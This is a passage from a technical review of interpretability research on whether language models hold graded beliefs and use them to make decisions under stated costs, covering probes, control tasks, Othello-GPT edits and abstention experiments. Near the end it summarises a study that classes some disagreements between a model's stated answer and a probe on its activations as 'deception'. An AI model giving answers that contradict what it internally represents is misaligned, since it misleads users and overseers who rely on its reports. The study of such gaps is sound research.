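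The features also affected the model's predictions. When Hanna and Mueller switched on the features for subjects, switched off those for objects and adjusted those for the ends of clauses, the model changed from preferring a comma to preferring "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. However, the features they examined account for only part of the mechanism. On a scale where 1 means the selected features fully reproduce the model's preference, these features scored 3.48 for sentences like this one and 0.20 for another type.

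They also asked Gemma-2-2b, a larger model, questions about complete garden-path sentences. It answered 71% to 83% correctly, but it hardly used the features that had distinguished the readings. Some of the features it used instead simply favoured "yes". A model may therefore represent two readings in one task but make little use of that representation in another task that depends on the same meaning.

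Some parsers are designed to keep several readings of a sentence at once. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) studies neural grammars that keep a fixed number of the most probable analyses after each word. These models' beliefs about a sentence's structure are explicit, because researchers can compute them by adding up the probabilities of the analyses that support each reading. Keeping fewer analyses increased the models' surprise when a garden-path sentence turned out to have the less likely structure, but their surprise was still much lower than that of human readers.

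Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, studied what happens to a language model's reading of a sentence after later words rule it out. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", "the deer" first seems to be the object of "hunted", but "ran" shows that it is the subject of the main clause. Ding measured how strongly a model predicted that the next sentence would have an object in the same position, as in "While the nurse washed the baby, …" rather than "While the nurse washed, the baby …".

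The experiment controlled for missing commas and for differences between verbs. In all 22 models, on the main set of sentences, the abandoned reading still made an object more likely. On average, it roughly doubled the odds, an effect 76% as large (in log-odds) as that of a sentence where the deer really was the object.

Ding located the source of the effect by replacing activations. A left-to-right model computes the vectors for "the deer" before it reads "ran", and doesn't change them later. When Ding replaced them with vectors from a version of the sentence where a comma had already ruled out the wrong reading, an average of 37% of the effect remained across nine models, and almost none remained in the two largest. Replacing the vectors for "ran into the woods" made almost no difference. After the sentence, the model's activations therefore encode the abandoned reading in one place and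 the corrected reading in another.

This differs from a single posterior that each new word updates, because "ran" would rule out the first reading for a Bayesian reader. But the lingering effect is on the grammar of the next sentence, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model still gives some probability to the man hunting the deer. When Ding asked models directly whether he did, the answer was often yes, but sentences with more yes answers didn't tend to show a larger effect on grammar.

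In a simpler experiment, Ding measured the effect on a factual prediction by giving models texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the withdrawn statement raised the odds of Thursday relative to Monday by a factor of about 2 to 10, compared with a text that put a different event on Thursday. Some of this increase could be reasonable, since corrections are occasionally wrong, and the experiment doesn't specify the correct probability.

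The best evidence for graded readings in Ding's results comes from comparing sentences. In all 22 models, the more strongly the model had expected an object after "hunted", the more the abandoned reading affected later text. So the strength of a reading varies by degree, but it is the model's own expectation, which may differ from how often that reading is correct.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how a model represents its beliefs about the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a distribution, given data in the prompt. These beliefs form smooth, curved surfaces in activation space. Edits that follow the curve change the intended belief with fewer side effects than straight-line edits. The paper gives the ambiguity of language as a reason to expect such belief states. To test for them in the same way with ambiguous sentences, an experimenter would need to know how often each reading is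 right, as in the bat example, where "Deal with the bat" refers to an animal three times in ten.

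## Whether the later layers use beliefs to choose actions

A successful probe is weak evidence that a network uses what the probe reads to choose actions. The probe may have calculated the quantity itself, which control tasks help researchers detect, or it may have read information that the later layers don't use, which interventions help them detect.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of 45 labels and keeps it in every sentence. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these labels, so a probe has to memorise each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real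 task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Accuracy can also be misleading when comparing layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

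*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its own probing method scored 74.5% on them, although other tests in the paper suggested that this method was the least able to learn a task by itself. The random labels depend only on the identity of the word, which the activations encode. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly one can encode the correct labels using the activations. A probe that needs a lot of training data or a complicated rule then scores worse, even if it ends up accurate.

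A good control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover an answer. Copying from earlier positions works more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat this control. For the household assistant, an experimenter could shuffle the probabilities among messages that contain the word "attic". A probe that only detects "attic" would do as well on the shuffled probabilities as on the real ones.

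### Editing the board in Othello

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, combined probes with interventions to study a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network, an eight-layer transformer, was trained to predict the next move in 20 million random games. It received only lists of moves, such as "E3", and never saw a board.

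After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that started with it from the training data.

They then trained probes to identify whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% they misclassified on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7% on the trained network but only to 25.4% on the untrained one. The same type of probe had access to the moves in both cases, so the trained network must have done most of the calculation of the board.

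The researchers edited the board by picking a square and adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They made these changes at the position of the latest move, in every layer from the fourth to the last, because later layers could otherwise have restored the original board from unedited activations.

They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors for the edited board, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. For another 1,000 positions that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for impossible boards, so its later layers must calculate moves from the encoded board.

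Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe works after all if it is trained to detect that distinction. The researchers could also control the network's moves by adding and subtracting vectors. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises this line of research as showing that the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

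This is the same division of labour as in the four-step argument, with a board in place of a belief. However, the moves determine the board with certainty, and predicting legal moves involves no losses. Nanda and colleagues also found hints of several separate circuits for predicting moves near the end of the game, so the network may not have a single decision procedure. The edits to BART and T5's representations of beakers were less precise, and they also involved no uncertainty about the beakers.

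A network can also predict accurately while its picture of the world is incoherent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but the map implied by their outputs contained impossible streets, and they performed worse when they had to take detours. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted planetary orbits well. When they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation.

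The 2025 paper also found that networks trained on Othello tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. A representation can merge such boards and still contain enough information to make the decision.

### Editing uncertain beliefs

Two experiments with small transformers have extended this method to probabilities. *Beliefs in feedback* replaces the encoded belief about one of two interacting agents with the belief that a different sequence of tokens would have produced. The edited transformer predicts the next token of that other sequence almost as well as an unedited transformer predicts the next token of its own sequence. The researchers also mixed the original and replacement beliefs in different proportions. They conclude that the network has learned how predictions depend on beliefs and hasn't just memorised which prediction goes with which belief.

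*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) studies networks that infer a hidden cause from some of its effects. When the researchers moved the activations by measured amounts along the direction that encodes belief in the cause, the networks' predictions for effects they hadn't yet observed changed as Bayes' rule requires.

These networks use their encoded beliefs, but they were trained to predict, and the ideal prediction depends only on the belief. An MBR decision about the bat also depends on the losses, so the later layers must combine them with p.

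### A direct test with the bat

An experimenter could test for this by editing the belief and varying the cost of asking in the same experiment:

1. Give the assistant messages with known posteriors, each followed by a statement of the cost of asking, c.
2. Train a probe to read p from the activations for the message, and check it against control tasks.
3. Edit those activations so that the probe reads a different probability, without changing the words of the message.
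4. Record the assistant's action for many combinations of the edited p and the stated c.

If the suffix makes MBR decisions from the encoded probability, it should switch actions at the two thresholds for asking, c/10 and 1 − c/4. Raising c from 1 to 2 should then move the switching points from 0.1 and 0.75 to 0.2 and 0.5. If the assistant chooses with some randomness, a switching point is the probability at which it is equally likely to choose either of two actions.

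The way the switching points move is better evidence than a single change of action, because many different edits might make the assistant call wildlife control. Suppose an edit raises the encoded p from 0.15 to 0.6. Different decision procedures would respond as follows:

| What the later layers do | Effect when c = 1 | Effect when c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare expected losses using the encoded p | None: ask before and after | Switch from storing to calling |
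| Use the encoded p but always assume that c = 1 | None: ask before and after | None: ask before and after |
| Choose from the wording and ignore the encoded p | None | None |
| Treat the edit as a push towards calling, whatever the losses | More calling | More calling |

The experimenter should also change another loss, because the prefix might encode only a plan for each cost of asking, and such plans would produce the right switching points for every value of c. Doubling the loss for calling wildlife control about a baseball bat from 4 to 8 should move the second switching point from 0.5 to 0.75 when c = 2. If the prefix encoded only a plan, the later layers would have to recover p from it to switch at the new point.

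Random edits of the same size should not have a comparable effect. Even if the real edit has no effect, the assistant may still use p, because it may encode p in several places and the experimenter may have changed only one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly warns that deleting a single direction from the activations doesn't test whether a network needs the information.

### Edits to confidence in language models

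Researchers have tested parts of this procedure on language models, usually with a choice between answering a question and abstaining. Here, p is the probability that the model's answer is correct.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) edited the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as it answered multiple-choice questions. They selected 25 questions where it had strongly preferred the correct answer to abstaining and 25 where it had preferred the correct answer only weakly. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first, then added or subtracted this difference on 500 other questions. Without edits, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest edit towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to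 7.0%.

Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from changes in confidence and 26% from changes in how confidence led to a decision. But they chose the 50 questions by comparing the model's probability for its best answer with its probability for abstaining. The edit may therefore contain a direct push towards or away from abstaining, like the push towards calling wildlife control in the last row of the table.

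Varying the stakes during the edits could have helped separate these explanations. Kumaran and colleagues varied a confidence threshold only in a separate phase, without edits. They told four models to answer only if their confidence was above T%, and raised T from 0 to 100. Whether a model abstained depended on both T and its confidence, which the researchers had measured earlier. Gemma barely responded to the threshold, though, until they tried 20 other wordings of the instruction and chose the most effective.

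If a model follows the instruction exactly, one extra point of confidence should offset one extra point of threshold. The estimates were 0.66 points for Gemma, 1.05 for DeepSeek, 1.49 for Qwen and 1.80 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also much too cautious. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was about 46%, it should always have answered, but it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces where Gemma 3 27B gets the confidence it states in words. The researchers corrupted the model's answer, then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring one position recovered part of the stated confidence, restoring another recovered almost all of it, and restoring a position next to the first recovered almost none. This locates information the model uses to report its confidence, but doesn't show that the model uses it to make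 decisions under a stated loss.

In the experiment most similar to the bat example, from *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), a model can answer a question alone or consult an expert. The researchers varied the expert's accuracy, fee and penalty for waiting, and copied activations between these conditions for the same question. They then measured how far this shifted the model towards asking or answering, after subtracting the effect of random edits of equal size. Because the question stayed the same, the edits mainly changed the model's encoding of the terms of the choice, which is like editing c instead of p in the bat example.

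Decoding and editing can also give different results. How much risk people take when gambling depends on whether their earlier results are settled or exist only on paper. *Representation Without Control* (2026) looks for this distinction in a language model's activations, then steers along the decoded direction to see whether the model's wagers change. As its title indicates, the paper describes a representation that doesn't control behaviour.

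None of these experiments both edits a belief and varies the penalty for asking, so it is still unknown whether the switching points in a language model would move as the MBR claim predicts.

### Decisions when the stakes change

Other studies have varied the stakes without editing any activations. They test only behaviour, but a model whose decisions don't depend on the stakes can't be making MBR decisions.

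In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. A model should answer only if its probability of being correct is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 when λ = 1 and 0.91 when λ = 10. The models still answered almost every question when λ was as high as 100. Their stated confidence didn't change much either, and telling them to use it made little difference.

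On HLE, a very difficult exam, GPT-5-nano's decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time when the penalty was 10 or more. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to the stated confidence outside the model, GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost 0, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. The stated confidence therefore contained information that would have improved the decisions. However, always abstaining would have scored 0, so the models were still too confident for their answers to be worth the risk.

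GPT-5-nano doesn't seem to have a general difficulty with expected values. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models chose between a simple gamble and a certain amount. GPT-5-nano took the gamble in 99.9% of trials where the gamble had the higher expected value and in 0.2% of trials where it had the lower one. The prompt supplied all the relevant numbers in those trials, but in the HLE experiment the model had to supply its own probability, and its decision procedure may have failed at that step.

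Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these steps in 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The prompt awarded 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so a model should answer only if its probability of being correct is above t. With t at 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with this line in the prompt, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The high abstention rate alone therefore doesn't show that the models were following the rule.

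Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was correct. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when Moon removed the question and left just the numbers. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, scored 0.46 with the question included. But when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

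*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports better results for more capable models. The researchers used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and how a social science experiment will turn out. For each case, they asked for three probability judgements and 13 decisions. Most decisions had a probability threshold of 5%, 10%, 20% or 33%, which the researchers stated directly, as the losses from two kinds of error, or as a bet.

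*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin and colleagues, 2026) estimates a single number for each case from some of a model's responses and uses it to predict the others. The number resembles a belief because it has to contain all the information that links the responses, and the chance of taking an action has to rise with it. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time.

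Smolin and Wilder also estimated the probability at which each model switched actions. Of the three models they compared in detail, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, switched closest to the stated thresholds. The wording made little difference to the strongest models, but weaker ones often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was described as a bet.

The strongest models came fairly close to passing this behavioural half of the threshold test. They may have done better than the models in the other two studies because they were more capable, but the tasks also differed. Smolin and Wilder asked about patients, players and experiments, while Moon, like Wang and colleagues, asked models to judge their own answers and sometimes withhold them. Training may have strongly biased models towards answering.

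Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have settled what happens inside the models. One number could predict all 16 responses even if the model worked out each response separately from the same evidence. They also found that different samples of written reasoning about the same case led to different stated probabilities. In two models, the reasoning text explained about half of the variation. When a model reasons in writing, part of its belief may therefore be in the text, where later computation can reuse it. If so, dividing the network at a single layer would miss part of the process.

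Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds, which the many-query theorem suggests should require a more informative representation. After training with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although a lower threshold should never lead to fewer answers. A version trained with four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, a threshold it hadn't seen in training.

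But this success depended on the prompt's wording. When Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, both versions answered over 90% of questions at the 0.75 threshold. The version with four thresholds was also trained on 50% more examples, so the variety of thresholds may not be the only reason it improved.

### Internal information that outputs leave unused

A model's activations can contain useful information that its outputs don't reflect. To find out whether a language model treats a statement as true, one can ask it or train a probe on its activations, and the two methods sometimes disagree. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Kevin Liu and colleagues, 2023) sorts these disagreements into three types. In confabulation, the model answers confidently although the probe indicates uncertainty. In heterogeneity, the output is more reliable for some questions and the probe for others. In deception,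 the output and the probe are both confident but contradict each other.

Only a few of the disagreements between the model's output and the probe's prediction were cases of deception. Most seemed to arise because the two came from different computations. So a probe can read an accurate estimate of truth that the model doesn't fully use in its answers.

In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) used such information in agents that call software tools. They decoded an output from each intermediate layer of Llama 3 models, as if that layer were the last, and measured how similar it was to the final output. They then trained a separate classifier to estimate, from these similarities, the probability that a tool call was correct. Using this probability to decide whether to make the call gave higher expected utility than strong alternatives at several levels of risk.

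This is a pipeline like Horvitz's LookOut. Its success shows that the layers contain information relevant to the decision, but the classifier also learned from examples which patterns tend to come with mistakes, so the language model itself may never compute the probability that the classifier produces.

Kumaran and colleagues found limited extra information in Gemma's activations just before its answer. Linear probes on these activations explained 58% of the variation in confidence calculated from the model's output probabilities and 39% of the variation in the confidence it reported in words. But probes on the same activations were only modestly useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they ranked the correct answer higher 59% of the time, compared with 62% for confidence calculated from the output probabilities.
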